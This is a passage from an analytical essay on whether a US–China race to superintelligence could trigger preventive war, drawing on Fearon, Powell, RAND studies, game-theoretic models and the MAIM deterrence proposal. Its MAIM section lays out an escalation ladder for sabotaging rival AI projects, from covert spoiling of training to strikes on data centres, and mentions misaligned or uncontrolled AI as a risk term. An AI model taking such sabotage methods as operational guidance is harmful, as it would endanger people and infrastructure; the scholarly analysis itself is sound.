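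The restraint that Copeland found in multipolar worlds would probably be weak in any case. A cyberattack or a missile strike on a few data centres would not exhaust the attacker's army, so the attacker would have little to fear from third powers and would mainly worry about retaliation. Rendall and colleagues, who draw on Copeland, find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks as harmless as AI research. They add that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be especially likely if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

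Theorists disagree about whether the danger would pass once one side had won. Some think a world with one dominant power is peaceful, because nobody is strong enough to challenge it. Nuno Monteiro disagrees, pointing out that the United States was at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War. Those two decades make up less than 10% of American history but more than 25% of the country's time at war. He argues that a sole great power comes into conflict with weaker states that refuse to go along with it. These states have no other great power to protect them, so some try to get nuclear weapons, and the sole great power may then attack to stop them.

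A country with a monopoly on AGI could end up in the same position. To keep its monopoly, it would have to stop everyone else from building AGI, which would get harder as chips and algorithms improved. Instead of one dangerous decision about attacking China, it would face a long series of decisions about attacking smaller countries. However, Monteiro's evidence comes from a period when the United States was strong but far from all-powerful. If superintelligence gave one state a decisive strategic advantage, resistance might be hopeless, and the result could be a peace that most people would not want.

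### How six months can become five years

Suppose the leading country is six months ahead when its AI systems start to speed up its research tenfold, while its rival continues at the old pace. The rival needs six months to reach the point where the leader's speed-up began. In that time, the leader makes progress that would have taken it five years at the old pace.

The gap grows steadily during this period. If L is the initial lead in years and s is the speed-up, then after t years the gap is L + (s − 1)t, measured in years of progress at the old pace. With L = 0.5 and s = 10, the gap grows from 0.5 years to 1.25 after one month, 2.75 after three months and 5, or s × L, after six months. For comparison, the best AI models of December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, were five years behind those of today.

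*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the same tenfold figure to illustrate how an intelligence recursion could fit a decade of AI development into one year. They think the leader's advantage might then last for years or even indefinitely. Nobody has measured a speed-up of that size. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is a twofold speed-up, which would turn a six-month lead into a year's worth of progress only if Chinese labs got no speed-up of their own.

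In practice, the rival would get some speedup from its own AI. If that AI already triples its pace, the rival reaches the leader's starting point in two months instead of six. A leader moving at ten times the normal pace would then be 20 months of normal progress ahead, instead of 60. In general, the gap is the initial lead multiplied by the ratio of the leader's speed to the rival's. A rival that steals the leader's model or copies its abilities through distillation can bring that ratio close to one.

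The lead in calendar time stays the same in this example. Once the rival has its own tenfold speed-up, it still reaches each milestone six months after the leader. The rival will have any new weapon design within six months of the leader inventing it, so the lead is decisive only if the leader builds and uses the weapon before then. This assumes that the rival eventually gets the same speed-up, which China might not manage with perhaps a tenth of the world's compute. In that case the lead would grow in calendar time as well.

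A speed-up of this size would leave little time for the quick mutual adjustment that Waltz relied on. A government that took three months to notice the change and agree on a response would fall behind by almost three years of progress at the old pace. It would also fit Copeland's description of a state that expects a steep decline and has only one rival to defeat. The world could be moving from two powers to one before either government had agreed on what was happening.

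### Whether such a lead would be decisive

A country five years ahead in AI research could not dictate to a nuclear power unless it could also avoid nuclear retaliation. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI will not make it possible to avoid retaliation.

Fearon points out that a country with nuclear weapons can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's. Before 1945, a country that small would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but it cannot safely invade and has not made the regime give up its weapons. Fearon reasons that if being vastly richer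 and better armed does not help the United States against North Korea, getting even richer through AGI will not help it much against China.

A country can escape retaliation by destroying the enemy's nuclear weapons before they are launched or by intercepting them in flight. For a first strike to work, the attacker has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps have to go right, and nobody can test the whole operation in advance. An AI could plan the strike brilliantly and still have no reliable way to estimate its chance of success. The defender can make the attack harder by using decoys or by choosing at random where to move its launchers.

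If a country has 200 separate launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Even at 99.9% each, there is an 18% chance that at least one survives. These figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A single flaw in the defender's command system could undermine that assumption and make the attacker's odds much better. Fearon thinks disabling the command system would work only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Countries can also protect these systems by isolating them from outside networks and using printed codes.

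He thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to build. Missiles can change course unpredictably or travel with decoys. Countries can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles, such as by smuggling them in like drugs or hiding them on the seabed near a port. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, they could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters cannot follow.

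Hendrycks and colleagues take the opposite view. They think AI might create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, find every mobile launcher, or make a missile defence good enough to prevent retaliation. They compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But they list these possibilities without explaining how an AI would find all the submarines at once, or what would happen when the other side responded. Fearon's argument is much stronger on the engineering.

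Fearon's weakness is that he relies on what people know today to describe what superintelligence cannot do. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and they cite a comparison between people pondering superintelligence and gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The warning is fair, but it does not help estimate the probability. Fearon anticipates this difficulty, arguing that if we may assume an AGI can do anything physics allows, the only sensible policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

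Timing matters more, I think, than either side's list of devices.

Fearon's countermeasures, such as building new launchers or hiding weapons abroad, take time. A country whose rival gained five years of progress in six months might not finish them soon enough. But the attacker would also have to build new hardware, such as sensors covering whole oceans, and Fearon stresses how slowly ideas turn into factories and working equipment. A surprise is most plausible where the attacker needs little new hardware, above all in hacking.

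A lead could also be dangerous even if it isn't decisive. Fearon accepts that AGI might reduce the damage a country should expect from retaliation. He doubts that this would tempt a leader into a planned attack, but in a crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, points out that a country could attack because it fears losing its nuclear deterrent, even if that fear is mistaken.

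Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a lesser advantage, "subnuclear dominance", in which a country can subdue its rivals without neutralizing their nuclear deterrent. A cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's infrastructure might be enough. Fearon responds that conflicts between nuclear powers resemble auctions more than wrestling matches. The weaker side can raise the risk of nuclear war, so the outcome depends partly on which side cares more about the dispute. The ability to raise that risk protects a government's survival better than its lesser interests. Fearon thinks AGI could help a country seize marginal territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. The leader in AI might therefore dominate many disputes but still be unable to conquer its rival.

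### What other countries change

Far more countries can disrupt a frontier AI project than can build one. Russia, for example, has missiles, spies and skilled hackers, and might prefer that neither the United States nor China gets superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if "any" rival considers the risk unacceptable. They call their overall plan the "Multipolar Strategy", even though they model its deterrence on the nuclear standoff between two superpowers.

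Extra rivals make a bid for dominance less likely to succeed. If each rival independently has a 30% chance of stopping a project, the project has a 70% chance of surviving one rival but only a 34% chance of surviving three. But each rival could also attack a harmless project by mistake. Covert attacks are hard to trace, as Mueller notes, so Washington might blame Beijing for an attack by Moscow.

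If Fearon is right, middle powers with nuclear weapons, such as Britain, France, India and Pakistan, can deter conquest whoever wins the AI race. Those without nuclear weapons would have to rely on a protector or try to get their own, as Monteiro's theory predicts. American allies also have some influence over the race, because the chip industry needs Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. An ally that withheld these supplies could slow an American project without attacking it.

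Smaller wars could draw the two powers into conflict even if neither wanted to attack the other's data centres. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) models this danger as the rate of smaller wars multiplied by the chance that great powers join on opposing sides, the chance that the fighting then escalates, and the chance that efforts to calm it fail. In 2024, there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time, and six outside states are involved in Sudan.

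During the Cold War, no proxy war turned into a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to careful and sometimes barely successful crisis management. Leaders had hours to decide and could deny responsibility for what their proxies did. AI could shorten that time and make denials less believable. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are already exchanging military knowledge, so a technique that works in one war can spread to others. Kempkey and colleagues judge it "somewhat likely" that proxy conflicts and alliances will raise the risk of great-power war, but they do not estimate by how much. Their argument also depends on advanced AI reaching smaller countries.

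Third countries also give the two leading powers a reason to cooperate. Fearon expects AGI's most serious effect on security to be giving individuals and small groups access to biological and chemical weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons despite their rivalry, and Washington and Beijing might do the same here. It would be harder, because the same biological knowledge is useful to both terrorists and drug companies.

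### When two resemble one, and when they resemble many

Two AI powers behave more like one when the leader can turn a discovery into usable power before its rival makes the same discovery. A six-month lead might be long enough to deploy a cyberweapon, but almost certainly not a network of sensors across the Pacific. A large advantage in compute helps because it can lengthen the lead. Secrecy helps too, if it keeps the rival from copying the discovery or preparing a defence. The rival's nuclear deterrent must also be weak enough for the leader to ignore, or the dispute minor enough that nobody would risk nuclear war over it.

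Two powers behave more like many when discoveries spread so quickly, through open weights, distillation or theft, that being first brings only a brief advantage. Secure nuclear forces have a similar effect because they protect countries that are behind in AI. Third states add to this effect if they can sabotage an AI project or cut off its supply of chips.

For now, the evidence from released models favours the view that two powers behave more like many than like one. Chinese developers are months behind and publish much of their work, and no known AI can disarm a nuclear power. A large speed-up inside one secretive laboratory could change this within months. Copeland's theory implies that the danger of preventive conflict would be greatest during that change, while the trailing country could still strike but expected to lose the chance soon.

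## Why an expected shift in power can lead to attack

War destroys people, money and equipment, so two governments that could foresee how a war between them would end would both gain by agreeing on that outcome without fighting. Likewise, a declining state of the kind Copeland describes should be able to demand good terms while it is still strong.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such a deal. First, governments have private knowledge of their own strength and determination and gain by bluffing about it, so each may misjudge what the other would accept. Second, no higher authority can hold a rising state to generous terms once it is strong enough to demand better ones. This commitment problem can cause a war even when each government knows the other's strength and determination.

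### A promise the rising state cannot keep

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. A war this year would decide who gets both. The declining state would win that war with probability 0.7, but its chance of winning will drop to 0.2 by next year. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, so the declining state's expected payoff from fighting now is 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.

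This year the rising state can offer at most the whole prize, worth 1. Next year the declining state could expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a war, so the rising state will leave it 0.1 and keep the rest. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to the declining state, less than the 1.3 it would get by attacking now, so it attacks. Both would do better by splitting each year's prize 70–30 in favour of the declining state, which would then get 1.4 instead of 1.3, while the rising state would get 0.6 instead of 0.5. But nothing would stop the rising state from taking 0.9 instead of 0.3 next year.

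A smaller shift leaves room for a deal. If the declining state's chance falls only to 0.5, a war next year would be worth 0.4 to it, so peace is worth up to 1.4, which is more than it gets by fighting now. A deal is also possible if war is costly enough. If war costs 0.5, fighting now yields 0.9, less than the 1 that the rising state can offer this year alone. A cost of 0.1 or 0.2 isn't enough, because it reduces what the declining state gets by fighting now and what it can hold out for next year by the same amount. With the original odds, war remains the better choice until it costs more than 0.4.

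In Fearon's own model the dispute goes on forever, and the states value each period's prize at δ times the one before, where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The declining state attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, and c is what war costs the declining state. Patient states have a δ close to 1, which makes the right-hand side tiny. Take the odds from the example (p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.8) and a δ of 0.9. Allowing for the fact that the rising state cannot take more than the whole prize, the declining state attacks unless war costs it more than six periods' worth of the prize. Leaders who care about the distant future are therefore more willing to fight a preventive war, because they would have to live with the worse terms for longer.

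In this model, the declining state may attack because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to drive hard bargains, though it would not have invaded the United States. Similarly, Beijing would have a motive to attack if it expected that an American superintelligence would force China to give way on Taiwan, trade and whatever else Washington cared about. Beijing could fear this without expecting a missile attack, so an American promise never to attack would not remove the fear.

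Fearon also applies the argument to 1914. German leaders feared that Russia would soon be strong enough to push harder in the Balkans and endanger Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise later, so there was no point in making it. Fearon does not think this logic produced the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Their expected decline made them more willing to risk war. Similarly, in a crisis such as a dispute over Taiwan, a government that expected to fall behind in an AI race might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

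A rising state can sometimes avert an attack by giving away part of its new strength. European powers called this "compensation" when a state that gained territory let the others gain some too. Fearon found that states can bargain peacefully over things that are themselves sources of power, as long as a small concession shifts power only slightly. AI chips meet this condition because a government can let its rival buy a few thousand more at a time, but a frontier model's weights don't, since a single copy gives the rival the whole model.

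### How large a shift, and how fast

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out a general condition for such wars. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more, from one period to the next, than the two states save by not fighting. In one version of the model, war destroys a share d of everything at stake, and the rising state's chance of winning goes up by Δ. If both states are very patient, the declining state attacks when

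Δ(1 − d) > d

If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys a third, the shift has to exceed 50 points. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough, not even one from certain defeat to certain victory.

The condition for a preventive attack can be met even though a nuclear war would destroy far more than half of what the United States and China care about, because an attacker would consider the damage it expects rather than the worst case. Suppose a government thinks that a strike on a few data centres has a 10% chance of starting a war that destroys everything, and would otherwise do little harm. The expected loss is then a tenth of the prize, and an 11-point shift in power would again be enough to meet the condition. This example somewhat overstates the incentive to attack, because a war in Powell's model settles the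 dispute for good, while a limited strike might only delay the rival by some months.

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. A 50-point shift within one period, roughly the time two governments need to negotiate a deal and carry it out, is far above the 11-point threshold. If the shift is spread evenly over five periods, each 10-point step is just below the threshold, and the states can agree on new terms after each one. With the tenfold speed-up discussed earlier, five years of AI progress would take six months, which is hardly enough time for one serious negotiation. The same change in the balance of power could happen peacefully if it took a decade.

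Powell shows that preemptive wars work in much the same way. If striking first brings a large advantage, a government that keeps negotiating loses some of its power by giving its opponent the chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that this alone often causes wars. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages mostly leave less room for a deal when the two sides already have a dispute. AI could create both a first-strike advantage and an expected shift in power if it made surprise cyberattacks much more effective while one side was pulling ahead.

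### Four conditions for an attack on an AGI project

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask when these pressures would lead a government to attack over AGI. They consider only the politics, not whether AGI is technically close. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same main conclusions.

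Whether leaders choose to attack depends on four variables. The first is the kind of power shift they expect. An attack is most likely if they think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be quick and the first country to reach AGI will keep its lead. If AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, the country behind has time to catch up and less reason to use force.

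Burdette and Demelash then ask whether an attack would work, and what the consequences would be for the attacker. Both depend partly on the target. An attack might set a rival back a long way if developing AGI depends on a few enormous data centres, but it would achieve much less against sites that are dispersed, hardened and duplicated. The consequences could include retaliation and a general war. The last variable is whether leaders believe that conflict with the rival is inevitable, either because the rival will attack or because it will make intolerable demands once it is stronger.

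Multiplying these factors gives a rough estimate of the benefit of attacking. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival's AGI would shift power decisively, a 50% chance that the rival would then exploit its position, and a 30% chance that an attack now would prevent this. On average, the attack would avert only 7.5% of the loss that the government fears (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3). A 10% risk of a nuclear war as bad as that loss would outweigh this benefit. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an attack can be a mistake even for a government that takes AGI seriously.

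Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios for preventive military action and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This may seem odd, since the state without AGI has more to fear.

The four variables may explain this. A country that already has AGI knows from experience what it can do. Its AGI could also help it plan an attack and defend against retaliation. If it is 90% sure that a rival's AGI would shift power decisively, still puts the chance of exploitation at 50%, and gives an attack a 60% chance of success, the attack would avert 27% of the loss it fears. That is 3.6 times the figure for the country without AGI. Powell adds that a state may attack when deterring a threat forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it once.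 A country with the only AGI could have this motive too, because it would have to keep ahead of every possible rival.

The finding is less certain if losing a monopoly does little harm. With these numbers, and if either country would suffer equally from launching an attack, the monopolist has the stronger motive only if its loss would be more than about 28% of the loss its rival faced. A country that never gets AGI might lose its independence, whereas one that loses its monopoly returns to the uncomfortable but familiar position of being one of two leading powers. The monopolist might also keep improving its own systems, so that the rival's first AGI would be far behind the best one. A monopolist strong enough to attack safely might not need to, because it could get what it wanted by threatening its rival or denying it chips.

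States with a nuclear monopoly have not always attacked to keep it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but did not attack the Soviet Union. Israel, then widely thought to be the only nuclear power in the Middle East, did bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor. The Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe, while Iraq could do little to Israel. This suggests that a monopolist would be much more willing to attack a weak latecomer than a strong one, so an American AGI monopoly might be more dangerous for a middle-sized country than for China.

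An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, also starts from Fearon's theory but concludes that there is a "significant risk of pre-emptive war" before any state gets superintelligence. (In the terms used here, most such wars would be preventive.) The two assessments are closer than they sound, because "low" and "significant" could both describe a 5% chance. They also rest on different premises. Superintelligence would shift power more than an AI that only matches people, and assuming a decisive shift removes one of the main reasons for restraint from the analysis.

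### What leaders believe, and what they think they can destroy

If, as the RAND paper suggests, leaders are more likely to attack when they believe in powerful AI, is it safer to tell them about it or to say little? Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raises this question in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) and thinks the answer is less obvious than most people would assume. But withholding this information is a poor way to prevent a war. Leaders would eventually notice that a rival was pulling ahead, and by then the shift would seem sudden, which makes it dangerous under Powell's condition. Leaders who learn early have time to disperse their data centres or negotiate.

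Belief alone may not be enough, however. In *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous*, Lee compared 12 shifts of power among the great powers between 1860 and 1945 to find out why only some led to war. He argues that the outcome depended on the declining state's military strategy. War was likely if that state had a manoeuvre strategy, which aims to win quickly by disrupting the enemy's forces. If it had only a strategy of attrition, which wears the enemy down, the shift was likely to pass peacefully. Strategy correctly predicted the outcome in a large majority of the cases.

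Lee's result rests on only twelve cases, all from before the nuclear age, and governments that already wanted a war may have chosen strategies that promised a quick one. Still, it supports Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on effectiveness. For AI, it implies that the danger depends less on how much a government fears its rival's project than on whether its generals or hackers can offer a quick way to stop it. A plan that required bombing new data centres every few months would resemble a war of attrition.

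The timing of an attack may depend on whether leaders can see a clear line that their rival is about to cross. Levy writes in *Preventive War* that even a limited shift in power can trigger an attack, and is most likely to do so when it takes a state across an important military threshold. Getting nuclear weapons is the clearest example. AGI has no equivalent of a first nuclear test, and researchers do not agree on its definition. That could delay an attack, because leaders would have no deadline for deciding. It could also cause an attack at the wrong moment, if a government mistook an impressive new model for the threshold.

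### Games of sabotage and restraint

Other researchers have modelled the race as a game in which each country chooses a policy without being able to rely on the other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. The numbers below are invented, but every prisoner's dilemma ranks the outcomes in this order. The American payoff comes first in each pair.

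| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by cooperating. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 2 each. Root finds that mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth but that mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing its policy alone.

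Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes the rivalry more intense and less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because players who expect to meet again can usually sustain cooperation by punishing betrayal. With the payoffs above, if one betrayal leads to mutual sabotage forever, a country that betrays gains 1 in the first round and loses 1 in every later round. Cooperation therefore holds if the discount factor is at least 0.5.

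Fearon's comparison with two gunslingers suggests why this may fail for AGI. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and the victim could not retaliate. Suppose that sabotage has some chance of crippling the rival permanently, so that the saboteur gets 4 in every later round. If that chance is 25%, cooperation holds only if the discount factor is at least 0.67. If it is 50% or more, cooperation fails however patient the two sides are.

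The last version of Root's game includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to others. These dangers could lead the two countries to cooperate in stopping AGI from spreading.

The one-round game does not describe the present well. The United States and China steal from each other's companies and restrict each other's supplies, but neither is known to be sabotaging the other's AI laboratories, as the equilibrium implies they would. Perhaps they do so in secret, or do not yet believe in AGI. A simpler explanation is that the risk of retaliation changes the payoffs enough that the game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

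*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines a milder choice. Each country can develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less on reducing risks. In its model, one country is certain to get AGI first, and acceleration makes the result more dangerous. Both countries accelerate if the gain from getting AGI first is larger than the perceived risk. If the risk is larger, mutual restraint becomes stable, because neither country gains by speeding up while the other holds back. Both might still race if each expected the other to.

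Katzke (2025) calls this kind of situation a trust dilemma and thinks it describes the race to superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does. The argument assumes that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. These assumptions might lead the United States to race, but they also imply that a race risks a great-power war, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy, so both countries should prefer that neither races. Fearon's article gives this view some support. He thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to coordinate if mistrust were their only problem, since they could talk. But talking is not enough if each side can gain a permanent advantage by racing in secret, which turns the trust dilemma back into the gunslingers' problem.

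### Why a shared disaster may not deter anyone

A larger potential disaster ought to make everyone more careful. David Tan, a finance researcher, argues that in a race to AGI it does not. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff. Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of trying, D the damage from a catastrophe and π the chance of success. For a nuclear first strike, success means destroying the enemy's weapons before they can retaliate. A country that does not strike keeps the status quo, worth 0, so striking pays only if the prize exceeds

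V* = [I + (1 − π)D]/π

With I = 1 and D = 100, a first strike with a 10% chance of success (π = 0.1) is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 910. With a 90% chance, the threshold drops to about 12. A secure second strike, meaning forces that can retaliate after an attack, keeps π low and the threshold high. More destructive weapons also raise the threshold. At π = 0.1, doubling D to 200 raises it from 910 to 1,810.

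For AGI, π is the chance that the system is aligned. The country that deploys it first has an expected payoff of πV − (1 − π)D − I. Tan assumes that the other country gets almost none of the prize but suffers just as much if the AGI is misaligned, so its expected payoff is −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following, and leading is better whenever V exceeds I/π. At π = 0.1 that threshold is 10I, however large D is.

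As in the nuclear case, deploying AGI is worth its risks only if the prize, V, exceeds 910. If V is between 10 and 910, each country rushes to deploy a system that it expects to do more harm than good, because letting the rival deploy one would be worse. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A larger D widens it. Tan expects that smaller AI disasters would not slow the race.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy an equally risky AGI if one's own country waits. In the nuclear standoff, waiting preserves the peace. If waiting could also lead to a world in which nobody deploys AGI, the comparison would be with 0 again, and the threshold would return to 910. This assumption also explains why Tan disagrees with Abraham and colleagues. In their model, a country that holds back makes the result safer, so the size of the danger matters, whereas Tan models a race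 already under way, in which holding back changes nothing. Which model fits depends on whether each government can tell that the other has stopped.

Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that the loser has no second-strike capability. If the loser kept a share S of the prize, the threshold for racing would be I/[(1 − 2S)π]. At a share of 40%, the threshold is five times as high as at zero, and at 50% there is no reason to race. Fearon's argument that nuclear weapons would still protect a country that lacks AGI implies that the loser's share would be well above zero.

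The "preemption" in Tan's title means deploying AGI before the rival, not attacking the rival. The countries in the model cannot attack each other, and the conclusion would change if they could. At π = 0.1 and D = 100, a country that lets its rival deploy AGI faces an expected loss of 90. It would accept losses of up to 90 from an attack that was certain to stop the rival for good, or up to 45 from one with an even chance. The prospect of disaster, which does not deter the countries from racing, would then give them a reason to attack, and that reason would grow stronger with the size of the disaster.

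This motive is stronger if a government trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and the rival's has only a 40% chance. In Tan's model, with the same I and D, it would deploy its AGI first to keep the rival from doing so, even if the prize were worth nothing. Governments that worry most about misaligned AI could therefore be among the most willing to race or to use force.

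### Whether speed or ambiguity is the greater danger

Powell's condition implies that a slow transition is safer than a fast one. Sarah Kreps argues nearly the opposite in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. In her view, the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other, so quick progress that everyone can observe would be safer.

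Kreps draws a comparison with the early nuclear age, between 1945 and 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Much AI progress is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. Kreps also hopes that governments could use AGI to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and that rivals running similar simulations might come to expect similar consequences. The AIs in *AI 2027* have the opposite effect, and Kreps accepts that governments could rely too heavily on flawed systems.

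Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows how ambiguity about military strength can cause a war. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at 50%. Russia refused to compromise because it thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japan could not correct this mistake by explaining its plans, since that would have helped Russia counter them. A government with a powerful unreleased AI model would have the same difficulty, because demonstrating a new way to break into Chinese networks, for example, would show China what to repair.

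But clearer information does not always bring peace. Powell points out that Britain made concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims, and went to war in 1939 after it had become more certain of them. In Fearon's model of preventive war, both states agree about their relative strength, and the declining one attacks because it knows it will be weaker later. Published test scores and visible data centres could prevent the kind of mistake that Russia made in 1904, but they could also show a government how fast it was falling behind.

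Kreps's argument also depends on fast progress being visible, but she recognises that a country could put itself at a disadvantage by disclosing its progress when its rival does not. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, adds that competitors cut corners on safety. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if others relax theirs. Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would make the ambiguous period very long. If recent forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right, the period will be short whether or not anyone chooses to speed up.

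Even where governments can choose, a shorter period is not necessarily safer. Cutting it to one-tenth of its length lowers the total risk of war only if the monthly risk rises less than tenfold. A faster race would leave fewer months in which a misunderstanding could occur, but power would shift more each month, and governments would have less time to negotiate over the shift.

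## Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A rising state cannot commit itself to future restraint, but its rival may be able to stop its rise. *Superintelligence Strategy*, released in March 2025, bases a theory of deterrence on this possibility. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. Their theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), holds that a government has little reason to bid for AI dominance if it expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt.

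### Why a rival's superintelligence is a threat either way

A government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has two things to fear. If the rival keeps control of the system, it could use the system to dominate everyone else, perhaps by making their nuclear deterrents useless. If the rival loses control, the system could kill people everywhere. If the government thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival loses control, and a 50% chance that a rival in control would use the system against it, the total risk is 60% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). Even if the government trusted its rival's intentions completely, the risk would still be 20%.

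Even the leading country's allies would therefore have cause to worry, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM. Khoja works at the same centre as Hendrycks.

The argument also requires that AI projects be easy to disable. Hendrycks and Khoja think they are, because frontier AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide underground easily. Most labs have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from the race. A developer whose project is both intolerable to rivals and easy to disable should expect them to sabotage it.

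All this assumes that the leader would get far enough ahead to dominate. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, which they wrote as members of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that makes recommendations to the US government. They note that China has stayed about six months behind, could probably steal an American model, and could protect its nuclear weapons from hacking. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. That is possible, for the reasons given earlier, but it means the whole theory depends heavily on the recursion, because a rival has much less reason to attack without one.

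### The ladder and the measures meant to steady it

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, which shows a government how far its rival has got. The second is covert sabotage, in which agents or hackers secretly spoil a model's training or damage equipment, and the developers may blame their own engineering. The third is overt cyberattacks on data centres or the power and cooling they depend on. The fourth is kinetic attacks, such as missile strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a last resort against the projects themselves. The top rung is wider hostilities, in which the attacker threatens targets unrelated to AI.

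Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence) lists more severe methods, including killing leading researchers, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the continental United States. Delaney thinks China would be far less likely to use the most severe methods.

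An escalation ladder gives the target a chance to back down before anyone is killed. It also suits an attacker who does not know what will work, because the attacker can try hacking first and does not need to bomb the project if hacking stops it.

Frightened governments might skip steps on the escalation ladder, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose measures to keep the standoff stable. Governments should tell each other in advance which projects would provoke sabotage and how severe it might become, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They should build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. They should allow inspections, possibly with the help of AI, so that they need not rely on spies alone. And they should avoid hardening their projects against sabotage, because a rival could see a buried data centre as preparation for a bid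 for dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists fewer requirements for a stable regime of this kind: each side needs to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it.

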